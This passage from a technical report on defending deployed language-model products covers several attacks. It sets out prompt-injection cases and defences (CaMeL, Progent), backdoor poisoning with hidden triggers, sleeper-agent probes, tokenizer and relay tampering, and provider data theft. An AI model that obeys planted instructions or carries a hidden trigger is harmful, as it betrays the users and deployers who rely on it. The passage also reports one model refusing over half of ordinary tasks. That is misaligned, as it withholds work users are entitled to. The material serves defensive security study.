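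3. The safe prompts cannot contain all of their own limits. Because the harm score is continuous, every safe prompt has a little room around it that is also safe. If the safe set contained its limits too, every other prompt would have room around it that contained no safe prompts. The space would then fall into two separate pieces, but it is connected.
4. So there is a prompt z that safe prompts approach but that is not safe itself. Its score cannot be above τ, because it is the limit of scores below τ. It cannot be below τ either, or z would be safe. Its score is therefore exactly τ.
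5. By the second step, D(z) = z. The score after rewriting is still τ, which is not below τ, so D is not complete.

Bhatt and colleagues also checked their theory with Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

### The proof on the interval from 0 to 1

Suppose each prompt is a number from 0 to 1, its harm score is that number, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold of 0.5. The rewriting function must leave safe prompts such as 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged. Because safe prompts can be arbitrarily close to 0.5 and the function is continuous, it must leave 0.5 unchanged too. That prompt's score therefore stays at 0.5, which is not below the threshold.

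The failure can be very small. For example, suppose a function leaves numbers up to 0.5 unchanged and replaces any larger x with 1 − x, so 0.6 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.1. This function is continuous, leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes every unsafe prompt safe. Only 0.5 remains at the threshold. The basic theorem guarantees only that a borderline prompt gets through unchanged, and it does not cover clearly harmful prompts.

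A deployer can make that borderline prompt harmless by leaving a margin. If real harm begins at a score of 0.5, the deployer can set the threshold at 0.4, so that the prompt that must get through under the theorem scores only 0.4. However, the filter will then also rewrite acceptable prompts that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

Giving up any one of the three properties also removes the contradiction. A function that turns every prompt into the same safe one is continuous and complete, but useless. A function that leaves numbers below 0.5 unchanged and maps all others to 0 is complete and changes no safe prompt, but it is not continuous at 0.5. Blocking gives up continuity in the same way, since a message just below the threshold passes unchanged while one just above it gets a fixed refusal.

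The theorem does not apply to most guard models, because they block messages rather than gently rewriting them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not cover output filters, human review or changes to the model's training. The paper's subtitle, about why defence wrappers against prompt injection fail, suggests a broader result than the paper proves.

Real prompts consist of separate words, with no continuous path from one to the next, and the paper has another result for that case. Suppose a rewriting function works on a finite list of prompts, leaves safe ones unchanged and makes every unsafe one safe. It must turn an unsafe prompt u into some safe prompt s. Since it also leaves s unchanged, the model receives the same input for both prompts. This is expected, because the filter is meant to replace attacks with something harmless. But the deployer should log the original message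 before rewriting it, or it won't be able to tell afterwards who attempted an attack.

### When more than a borderline prompt gets through

Bhatt and colleagues also prove that a whole region of unsafe prompts remains unsafe after the rewriting. This stronger result requires a measure of distance between prompts and a condition on steepness.

Suppose that rewriting leaves any two prompts a distance d apart no more than K × d apart, and that the harm score changes by at most ℓ for each unit of distance that rewriting moves a prompt. Take an unsafe prompt x at distance d from the borderline prompt z. Since z does not move, x ends up within K × d of it, and so has moved at most (K + 1) × d. The harm score of x has therefore fallen by at most ℓ × (K + 1) × d. If the score started further above the threshold than that, x is still unsafe after rewriting.

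This happens when the harm score rises from the boundary at a rate G greater than ℓ × (K + 1). Bhatt and colleagues roughly estimate G at 5 from published data on Meta's Llama-3-8B, and they assume that ℓ and K are both 1 for a hypothetical filter. If the threshold is 0.5, a prompt 0.02 from the boundary would then score 0.6. Rewriting could lower that by at most 0.04, to 0.56, which is still above the threshold.

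The condition often fails. In the example on the interval, G, ℓ and K are all 1, and 1 is not greater than 2, which is why at most one prompt gets stuck. In general, the condition can hold only if the score rises more steeply towards harm than it changes along the path the rewriting takes. A good filter would be designed to move prompts in the direction that lowers the score fastest, which makes the condition harder to meet.

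Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They sent it prompts and mapped the harm scores by how indirectly each prompt asked for something harmful and how much it appealed to authority. The map had scores in 82 cells. They simulated rewriting the prompts by moving points around the map. To meet the steepness condition, they used a function that moved prompts almost sideways, at 89.5 degrees to the direction that lowers the score fastest. Three cells stayed unsafe, as the theorem predicted, and so did 65 others. A function that could jump up to eight cells towards safety left none unsafe.

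## The CaMeL design, which keeps untrusted text away from decisions

Filters and better models make it less likely that a planted instruction works, but neither can rule it out. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, describes a design that limits the damage even when a model follows the instruction. The design is called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". It changes only the wrapper, so a deployer can use it with unmodified models.

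### Planning before reading

CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an assistant between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but receives no text from outside. A quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) credits the CaMeL researchers with finding that the quarantined model in his design can still return a false value, such as an attacker's email address. CaMeL adds an interpreter that tracks and checks the values the quarantined model returns.

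A request passes through CaMeL in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python, a common programming language. It sees the request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails, documents or web pages.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and makes the tool calls. When the program needs a fact from an outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which must return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
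3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it. These tags are the capabilities in CaMeL's name, as Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain. A value worked out from other values inherits their tags, so an address taken from an untrusted email is untrusted too.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short function that examines the arguments and their tags and then allows or denies the call. The product can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy would not allow by itself.

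### Sending Bob a document

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model might write this program, shown here in simplified form:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
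document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An attacker has added a line to the notes that tells the assistant to email every file to a stranger and then delete the notes. An ordinary agent reads the notes and may do both. In CaMeL, the privileged model finished writing the program before anything opened the notes, and the program has no step that deletes a file or collects other files. The added line may still affect the quarantined model's output, but that model can only return an address and a title.

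The policy matters because the attacker can still change those two values. For example, the policy might allow an email to be sent only if the recipient already has permission to read the attached document.

| Aim of the planted text | Result under this policy |
|---|---|
| Add a step, such as deleting the notes | No effect |
| Replace Bob's address with a stranger's | The policy stops the email |
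| Replace it with the address of a colleague who may read the document | The document goes to the wrong colleague |
| Name a document that Bob may not read | The policy stops the email |
| Name a different document that Bob may read | Bob gets the wrong document |

The policy can also stop a legitimate email. If Bob is a client who has never had access to the document, the assistant must ask the user before sending it to him, even though nobody has tampered with the notes.

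The same restrictions would have helped against the Salesforce attacks, because a program for summarising one lead would not contain a search for other customers' records.

### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo has 97 ordinary simulated tasks for agents that use tools, covering banking, travel, office work and Slack messaging. Testers combine the tasks with attacks hidden in the text that the tools return, which gives 629 combinations in one version and 949 in a later one. They count how many tasks the agent completes and how many attacks succeed.

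*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives a completion rate of 67%, which probably comes from the first version of the CaMeL paper.

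CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens, so a deployer charged by the token would pay nearly three times as much. The deployer could save some money by using a smaller quarantined model, since extracting an address is easier than writing a program. Willison notes that this smaller model could run on the user's machine. The company hosting the privileged model would then never see the contents of the user's emails.

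The 77% is CaMeL's best result. Other tests, including re-runs by outside researchers, produced much lower figures. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, could not fully reproduce the published results, so they quoted CaMeL's own figure for GPT-4o beside their measurement of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which introduces a competing defence, ran the released CaMeL code through an adapter. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks.

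| Test | Completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Published, o3 | 77% | 84% undefended |
| Published, GPT-4o | 53.6% | 83% undefended |
| Re-run in *SecureClaw* | 29.9% | 60.8% with SecureClaw |
| Banking re-run by Garby and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 66.7% with CaMeL's policies off |

Some of this spread reflects the choice of model, and some probably reflects how carefully each team set CaMeL up. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing that output, so it needs a description of the format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) had to add these descriptions to get reasonable results. A deployer will probably have to add one for every tool it connects.

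The banking re-run also separates the effect of planning first from that of the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a program for the user's task, so planning first was generally enough to stop it. Attacks succeeded in five of 622 completed runs with the policies off and in none of 588 with them on, but turning them on also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by almost half.

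These numbers probably make the policies look worse than they are. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and its designers did not write them to beat CaMeL. An attacker who knew that the program could not change would try to change an address or an amount instead, and only the policies can stop that. The benchmark probably also overstates the loss of usefulness, because some of its tasks require a payment based on an untrusted file. In a real product, the user could approve the payment.

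### Whether newer models still need it

The AgentDojo benchmark has become less informative as models have improved. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided its tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5. They succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5, but that model also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when no attack was present.

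Simpler defences also get perfect security scores. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues had an extra model remove suspicious instructions from each tool's output before the agent read it, no attack succeeded, and GPT-4o still completed 74% of the ordinary tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak, and did not treat their filter as a definitive solution.

Attackers succeed much more often when they adapt and try again. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, which Narisetty and colleagues cite, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. A better argument for CaMeL than its AgentDojo score is that repetition does not help an attacker rewrite its program, which exists before the model reads any of the attempts.

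CaMeL also reduces usefulness less with stronger models, which write better programs. On a separate benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered completion rates by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. They tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, so completion rates would probably fall further in a product that enforced them.

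CaMeL may add more overhead for agents that work by looking at a computer screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a 2026 paper on such agents, reports that output rose from about 13,000 tokens to 456,000 on 17 tasks. Part of that increase may come from the repeated attempts the researchers allowed with CaMeL.

### Who writes the policies

CaMeL's designers acknowledge that prompt injection is "not fully solved" and that people must write and maintain its security policies. Willison doubts that ordinary users can write and maintain them, since he finds such rules difficult even after two decades in application security. In a finished product, the deployer can write them instead. A furniture shop whose assistant can look up orders and change an address needs only a couple of policies. Tallam and Miller warn that a large company with hundreds of tools may end up with inconsistent and duplicated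 policies, and they recommend shared rules that many tools can reuse.

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a system from the University of California, Berkeley and two other universities, has a language model write the permissions for each task. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first permissions allow only a search for that email. In it, Alice turns out to ask for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the model proposes permission to read emails and post to Slack.

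A solver, a program that answers questions in logic, then compares the old and new permissions. If the old set already allowed every tool call that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. For example, one of the recent messages might contain a planted instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If the model then proposes permission to send email, the solver recognizes that this permission is new, and Progent holds it for approval.

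With GPT-4o, Progent reduced the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, with every added permission approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the permissions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the permission changes were additions, which suggests that users would not need to give approval very often.

Progent checks the name and arguments of a tool call but, unlike CaMeL, does not track where the arguments came from. If the permissions allow email to any address, an attacker's address will pass the check. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct permissions, and that it does not protect the text an agent writes.

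Narisetty and colleagues, whose company builds tools of this kind, tested Progent with a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to trick the model that writes the permissions succeeded 2.6% of the time, but its gentler wording may also have made it less persuasive to the agent. With Progent, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls.

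Other systems write policies before or between tasks. In *ActGov* (2026), a model drafts the policies from tool descriptions, records of normal use and past attacks. A solver must confirm that they satisfy fixed safety rules before the deployer uses them, so it adds no delay while the product is running. Le and colleagues have a model write a new policy after each harmful failure. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, this cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 49% to 0.42% without any loss on ordinary tasks. However, their system adds the policies to the prompt, and no code enforces them.

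A policy can also stop a task halfway, after the deployer has paid for the earlier steps. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security assistant that investigates an alert and then tries to disconnect a computer without the approval its policy requires. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program before any tool runs and reports any path that breaks the policy to the model, which can then add the missing step. CaMeLoT may reject some safe programs because it only approximates how loops behave.

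### Approvals that people stop reading

CaMeL asks the user about every call that a policy cannot settle, which brings back the problem of drivers who press a confirmation button without reading. Tallam and Miller suggest allowing low-risk reading after a basic check, asking for a light confirmation when untrusted data would change the user's own files, and keeping the strictest checks for payments and outside emails.

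CaMeL could make those questions easier to answer because its interpreter tracks where each value came from. For example, "Send to this address, found in the meeting notes?" gives the user more information than "Send email?"

### Tasks that depend on what the text says

CaMeL's program has to cover the whole task in advance. It can handle "if this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" because the privileged model can write code for both outcomes without reading the email. An attacker who controls the email can choose between those outcomes but cannot add another.

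CaMeL is poorly suited to requests such as "do whatever this file says". Garby and colleagues found that for one such task, the privileged model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. Text in the file could then trigger any of the tools, which defeated the purpose of planning first. Two attacks succeeded this way with the policies off.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere accept this restriction as a deliberate trade-off. The designs they recommend prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). This seriously limits a general assistant but matters much less for a shop's support agent, which handles the same few requests all day.

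Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that relaxes the restriction slightly. While writing the program, before reading any outside text, the model can mark particular untrusted values as acceptable for a sensitive tool. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, twice the share CaMeL completed with its policies on. Across three models, Randori resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 runs.

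In both failures, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. One of the two attacks counted as successful in CaMeL's original evaluation worked the same way. The other was a hotel review that the agent quoted word for word, which AgentDojo wrongly scored as a successful attack. Tracking the source of data cannot detect a false file when the user has told the agent to rely on it. A company could reduce this risk by paying only accounts on its own list of suppliers.

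False statements can also do harm without a tool call. If an attacker plants a false claim that a product has been recalled, the assistant may repeat it in a summary and the user may act on it. The CaMeL paper explicitly leaves this problem out of scope. A deployer can show which document a statement came from, or add an output filter, though the filter will miss some false statements and flag some true ones.

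CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types. A user who pastes a stranger's email into the chat passes any instructions in it straight to the privileged model. Products could offer a separate field for pasted text and tag that text as untrusted.

### Leaks between secure parts

Many business products use several agents, and giving each one its own copy of CaMeL does not fully protect them. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that read a database of job applicants, an agent that sent messages, and an orchestrator that instructed both. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

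The first two programs, for the database and the orchestrator, did not change. But the orchestrator's program inserted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the entire request as coming from its user and added a step that emailed the data out. In the researchers' larger test, every attack that got past CaMeL worked this way, though such attacks were rare, at 0.5% with GPT-4.1 and 0.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels stopped all of them.

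The interpreter can also leak information. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL updates a variable's tag only when a line of the program changes the variable. If a secret, such as a bank balance, determines whether that line runs, an unchanged variable also reveals something about the secret but carries no tag. Their replacement interpreter prevents this leak, and they proved its guarantees with the proof checker Lean. For most products, a wrong address is probably more urgent, since this leak requires a program with a particular structure.

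### From prototypes to products

CaMeL requires a deployer to rebuild its agent around the interpreter, whereas Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two widely used kits for building agents, and to OpenHands, a finished coding agent. They tested these connections on AgentDojo's tasks, so the results show that the connections work but not how customers would experience them.

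There are also some signs of commercial use. LaunchSafe, which ran the independent Progent test, says it builds its security tools on the same principle of enforcing rules outside the model. Narisetty and colleagues mention a deployed version of FIDES, a related design that tags data by source, and warn that it treats a value as trusted if someone forgets to tag it.

A company that builds its own agent can choose between these designs, and Progent is easier to add to a product already on sale. A company that subscribes to a vendor's agent usually cannot replace the software that plans the agent's steps, so it has to ask the vendor whether untrusted text can influence which tools the agent calls.

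## Checking downloaded weights and rented model services

All the measures so far assume that the deployer is running the model it chose and nobody reads or alters the messages travelling to and from it. A deployer that downloads weights can check much of this itself, while one that rents a service relies mostly on other companies' promises, though it can test a few of them.

| Question | Weights on the deployer's machines | Rented service |
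|---|---|---|
| Is this the model its maker released? | Compare file hashes | Compare answers, which is much less certain |
| Does it have a hidden trigger? | Run a scanner, which will miss some | Guess the trigger |
| Who can read the prompts? | The deployer decides | Plant fake secrets and see whether anyone uses them |
| Did the reply arrive unaltered? | No outside company handles it | Check a signature, if the provider offers one |
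| Will it behave the same next year? | The weights stay fixed | Only until the maker changes or retires it |

### Checking the download

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one byte of the file does. The deployer computes the hash of its download and compares it with the one the model maker published. A match shows that the copy is exact, but not that the original is safe. The check is worthless if an impostor supplied both the file and the published hash.

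In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated the danger with PoisonGPT, an open-weight model altered to give false answers to particular questions. The company uploaded it under an account name one letter away from that of the original maker, EleutherAI. According to SC Media, the altered model passed benchmarks and responded normally in most contexts. A general quality test would therefore have missed the change, but comparing the model's hash with that of the genuine one would have revealed it.

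A model download includes other files besides the weights, such as the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers a model processes and converts the model's output back into text. The security company ControlPlane describes an attack that changes the tokenizer file but not the weights. The attacker picks a symbol that appears reliably in the output, such as the square bracket that closes a list of tool calls, and makes the tokenizer replace it with other text. The product could then send data to the attacker while the user sees a normal result. Checking only the weights would miss this change, so a deployer needs to hash every file.

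A deployer can keep approved model files on its own server and let products load only those. Next Gen Operator, a newsletter, objects that the company then gets new releases later and has another server to maintain. The delay matters little for a toy or a car, which doesn't need a new model on the day it comes out.

Anyone who re-uploads a model can attach the wrong licence to it, so the deployer should read the terms on the maker's own page and keep a dated copy with the model's hash.

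Few downloaded models come with their training data, where a planted behaviour would usually begin. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones such as Ai2's OLMo, which come with their data and code. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

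### Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

Testers find a backdoor only if they happen to use its trigger. If the trigger is three words in a fixed order, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible triggers.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a trigger can also escape checks on the training data. They told a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German.

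The next experiment mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Without clean lists, even 20 times as many poisoned ones produced German at most 4% of the time, which is surprising because one would expect clean data to dilute the poison.

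Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. Suppose a prompt's "German score" is the sum of two contributions, one from the number task and one from the name Michael, and the poisoned examples require a score of 1. Training favours small weights. If the task is a strong signal (3, say) and the name a weak one (1), the smallest weights that work are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the name, because 3 × 0.3 + 1 × 0.1 = 1. An ordinary question from Michael has no number task, so it scores only 0.1 and gets an English answer.

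The clean lists contain the task without the name and must score 0, so the task's weight falls to 0. The name then has to supply the whole score, so its weight rises to 1. An ordinary question from Michael now scores 1 and gets an answer in German.

An auditor could therefore read the poisoned examples and see only numbers, or train a model on them alone and see nothing unusual. The auditor could then test the finished model for weeks without typing "Michael". So a model maker's assurance that it screened each batch of data is weaker evidence than it sounds.

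The effect also appeared with training data other than number lists. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on archaic bird names, adding clean examples raised the share of answers in a 19th-century style from 8.1% to 71.9% when the prompt mentioned Michael. The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. In an experiment with examples of cheating on tasks, the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. All the language models were small, and the pattern had exceptions. One copy of Google's Gemma, trained on 100,000 poisoned lists, learned to answer in German without any clean data.

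Microsoft published a scanner in February 2026 that looks for backdoors in open-weight models without knowing the trigger. Models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them, so the scanner gets a model to reproduce fragments of its training text, tries those fragments as triggers, and looks for the unusual internal patterns that a real trigger causes.

The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models (88%) that Microsoft had trained to give one fixed reply when triggered, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, so it is less suited to a trigger like "Michael", which changes the language of every answer. A clean scan justifies more confidence in a model, but the deployer still needs an enforcement layer, which checks tool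 calls whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### Reading and steering the model's internal activity

While a model runs, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it updates at each layer. A deployer that runs the weights itself can read and alter these lists without changing the weights.

The simplest way to read a model's internal activations is with a probe, a small classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so a probe on one layer needs about 4,000 multiplications per token. The model itself needs about 8 billion, roughly two million times as many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found that probes recognised conversations with a risk of serious harm about as well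 as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. Probes therefore suit devices with no room for a guard model. The deployer still has to collect labelled examples and train a new probe for each new model.

Probes may also help detect behaviour set off by hidden triggers. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic tested models they had deliberately backdoored. They built a probe by comparing a model's internal activity when it answered yes and when it answered no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The probe separated harmful from normal behaviour almost perfectly, although it was built without any information about the trigger. The researchers cautioned that backdoors that arose by accident might be harder to detect.

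Steering means adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity at run time, to push it towards a behaviour such as refusing. It adds almost no computation, but it can make the answers worse. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made a small Microsoft model more resistant to jailbreaks this way, but it also did worse on several general benchmarks, even with harmless questions. A toymaker could steer only when a probe flags the conversation, which would confine most of the loss of quality to conversations that are already going wrong.

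The deployer can also restrict the output format. As the model writes, ordinary code removes every token that would break a set pattern, and the model chooses among the rest. A car assistant restricted to 12 permitted commands cannot produce any other command, and a toy could pick from a numbered list of approved lines. Some hosted services offer this too. The restriction guarantees only the form of the output, so the model may still choose the wrong command. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that strict formats made models reason less well. Letting the model work out its answer freely before converting it to the required format avoids some of that loss but takes longer.

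### Secrets planted in two million prompts

A customer that cannot see inside a rented service can still plant something worth stealing in the prompts it sends. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos did this on a large scale.

From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. The prompts contained web links and working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys. Each link or key appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it identified the prompt that someone had read, along with its model, privacy setting and router (a service that passes requests on to other companies' models).

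Outsiders broke into three companies that host models, and KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* gives the fullest account of what they took. In the largest breach, the attacker stole every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and tried some of the keys Dragos had planted in them within hours. Some stolen keys came from requests that the host had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attacker was copying traffic as it arrived. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that none of the three hosts knew about the intrusion until Dragos told them, and that the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the hosts were also processing those.

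In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a "zero data retention" flag, which is supposed to stop a provider from routinely storing prompts. The flag does not prevent an intruder from copying prompts as they arrive.

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace, which sends each request to the cheapest seller, some sellers recorded the prompts and tried the passwords in them. One of them, apparently using a home connection in France, typed each login attempt by hand. *Dragos Canary Study* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. This is a separate risk for a deployer, because a stranger's instructions would then sit beside its own system prompt.

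Dragos also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. Somebody posted the link from one prompt in a workplace chat 24 days after the prompt was sent, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes.

MiniMax, a Chinese model maker, published its own explanation on 24 November. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them and automatically opened some. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the routes it had confirmed, and had found no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise reached third parties.

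OpenRouter, a large router, removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some of them as a precaution. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) says the tests showed no breach of OpenRouter itself, and that the company is adapting the method to run its own checks continuously.

These numbers are a minimum, because a thief who reads prompts for business secrets and ignores the AWS keys would leave no trace in such a test. Other incidents in the same months had different causes. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a coding agent at the host Together AI published a credential that opened a private store of customers' prompts. A breach at another host, Fireworks AI, exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product, according to *Fireworks AI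 Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026). Many of Notion's users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

A deployer can reduce its exposure by buying directly from the company that runs the model, so that fewer companies handle its data. If it uses OpenRouter, it can restrict requests to zero-retention endpoints and exclude providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. With little effort, it can also plant its own fake keys and treat any use of them as an incident. The most dependable measure is to leave passwords and unnecessary customer data out of the prompt, which also limits prompt injection. For example, a furniture shop's assistant can discuss a late sofa delivery without sending the customer's surname to anyone.

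### Replies altered on the way

An intermediary that can read a reply can usually change it too. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied relays, which pass messages between an agent and a hosted model. People often use them to save money or get around regional restrictions. Encryption protects the messages on each side of the relay, but the relay has to decrypt them in between, and the agent cannot tell whether a tool call is the one the model produced.

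In their attack, the relay replaces one field of a tool call, such as the edit that a coding agent is about to make. It then uses the customer's own key to prompt the same model to rewrite the surrounding text so that the style is consistent. In tests on real bugs in Django, a toolkit for building websites, the altered fix passed the public tests and defeated a hidden security check in 69.0% of cases. On a benchmark for general agents, the relay misdirected the agent in 89.1% of tasks, compared with 42.6% for ordinary prompt injection. The relay does better because it changes the tool call directly and doesn't have to persuade the model to do so.

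This also happens outside the laboratory, though apparently not often. In a survey cited by Luo and colleagues, nine of 428 routers on public markets inserted code into replies, and 17 used credentials that the researchers had planted.

The remedy they propose, called sign-c, is a digital signature that the model's server adds before a reply reaches the relay.

1. The server puts the tool call into a standard form, so that harmless reformatting along the way does not matter.
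2. It computes a signature from that form with a private key, which the relay does not have.
3. A small program next to the agent checks the signature before the agent acts. If anyone has changed the tool call, the check fails.
4. The same program expects a signature on every reply that comes by that route, so a relay cannot get round the check by deleting it.

In tests on a widely used relay, sign-c rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones. It added 0.0167% to the response time, or half a millisecond on a three-second reply.

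A deployer cannot introduce signatures alone, because the company running the model has to produce them. The signature also covers only the parts of a reply that cause actions. That would protect a car's door locks, but a relay could still rewrite what a toy bear says to a child, so a toymaker would need signatures on the words as well. Until providers offer signatures, a deployer's best protection is to connect directly to the provider. An enforcement layer also helps, because it applies the same rules to a tool call whether the call came from the model or from a dishonest relay.

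### Models that change or disappear

A signature shows which server sent a reply, but not which model was running there. A host might run a compressed version of an open-weight model to save money, without telling its customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared answers from rented Llama models with answers from Meta's released weights. At 11 of 31 endpoints, the answers differed by more than chance would explain. The difference may be harmless, but a deployer's tests are less useful if its product runs a different model from the one it tested.

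A closed model has no published weights to compare with, but the deployer can send it the same test questions every day and watch for changes. Small test sets are not very informative. If an assistant fails four of 200 safety questions one week and ten the next, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. The deployer would have to repeat the questions several times before blaming the provider.

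Version pinning prevents the most common surprise, in which a general name such as "latest" starts pointing to a new model. Pinning works only if the maker keeps the dated version unchanged, and it does not freeze the filters or other software that a host places around the model. Deployers should therefore keep testing a pinned model.

Model retirement dates matter most for products that people keep for years. The GPT-5 version that OpenAI is retiring in December 2026 will have lasted 16 months. At that rate, a car used for 12 years would need nine models, each of which could respond differently to the same system prompt. The carmaker would have to pay for nine rounds of testing, most of them after it has stopped selling the car.

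Small companies may not survive that long. Embodied sold Moxie, a children's robot that cost about $800 and relied on a language model in the cloud for conversation. In December 2024 the company announced that it was closing and that the robots would soon stop working. It later released software that let owners run their own server, so families with some technical skill could keep using the robot.

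A deployer can prepare for this before the first sale. It can keep the wrapper separate from any one model, save its test questions, and make sure that basic functions, such as a car's heating, work with no model at all, so that they don't depend on a contract with an AI company. It can also tell buyers how long it will support the assistant.

Deployers can keep using open-weight models indefinitely, which makes them attractive for products with long lives. But a jailbreak discovered in year three will still work in year ten unless the wrapper blocks it. The software that runs the weights also needs security updates. In November 2026 an intruder used a flaw in SGLang, a popular open-source program for running models, to get into a hosting company's servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed customers' requests as the server processed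 them, even those in its "confidential mode". A deployer running SGLang on its own machines would have had to install the same fix.

### What a deployer gives up with open weights

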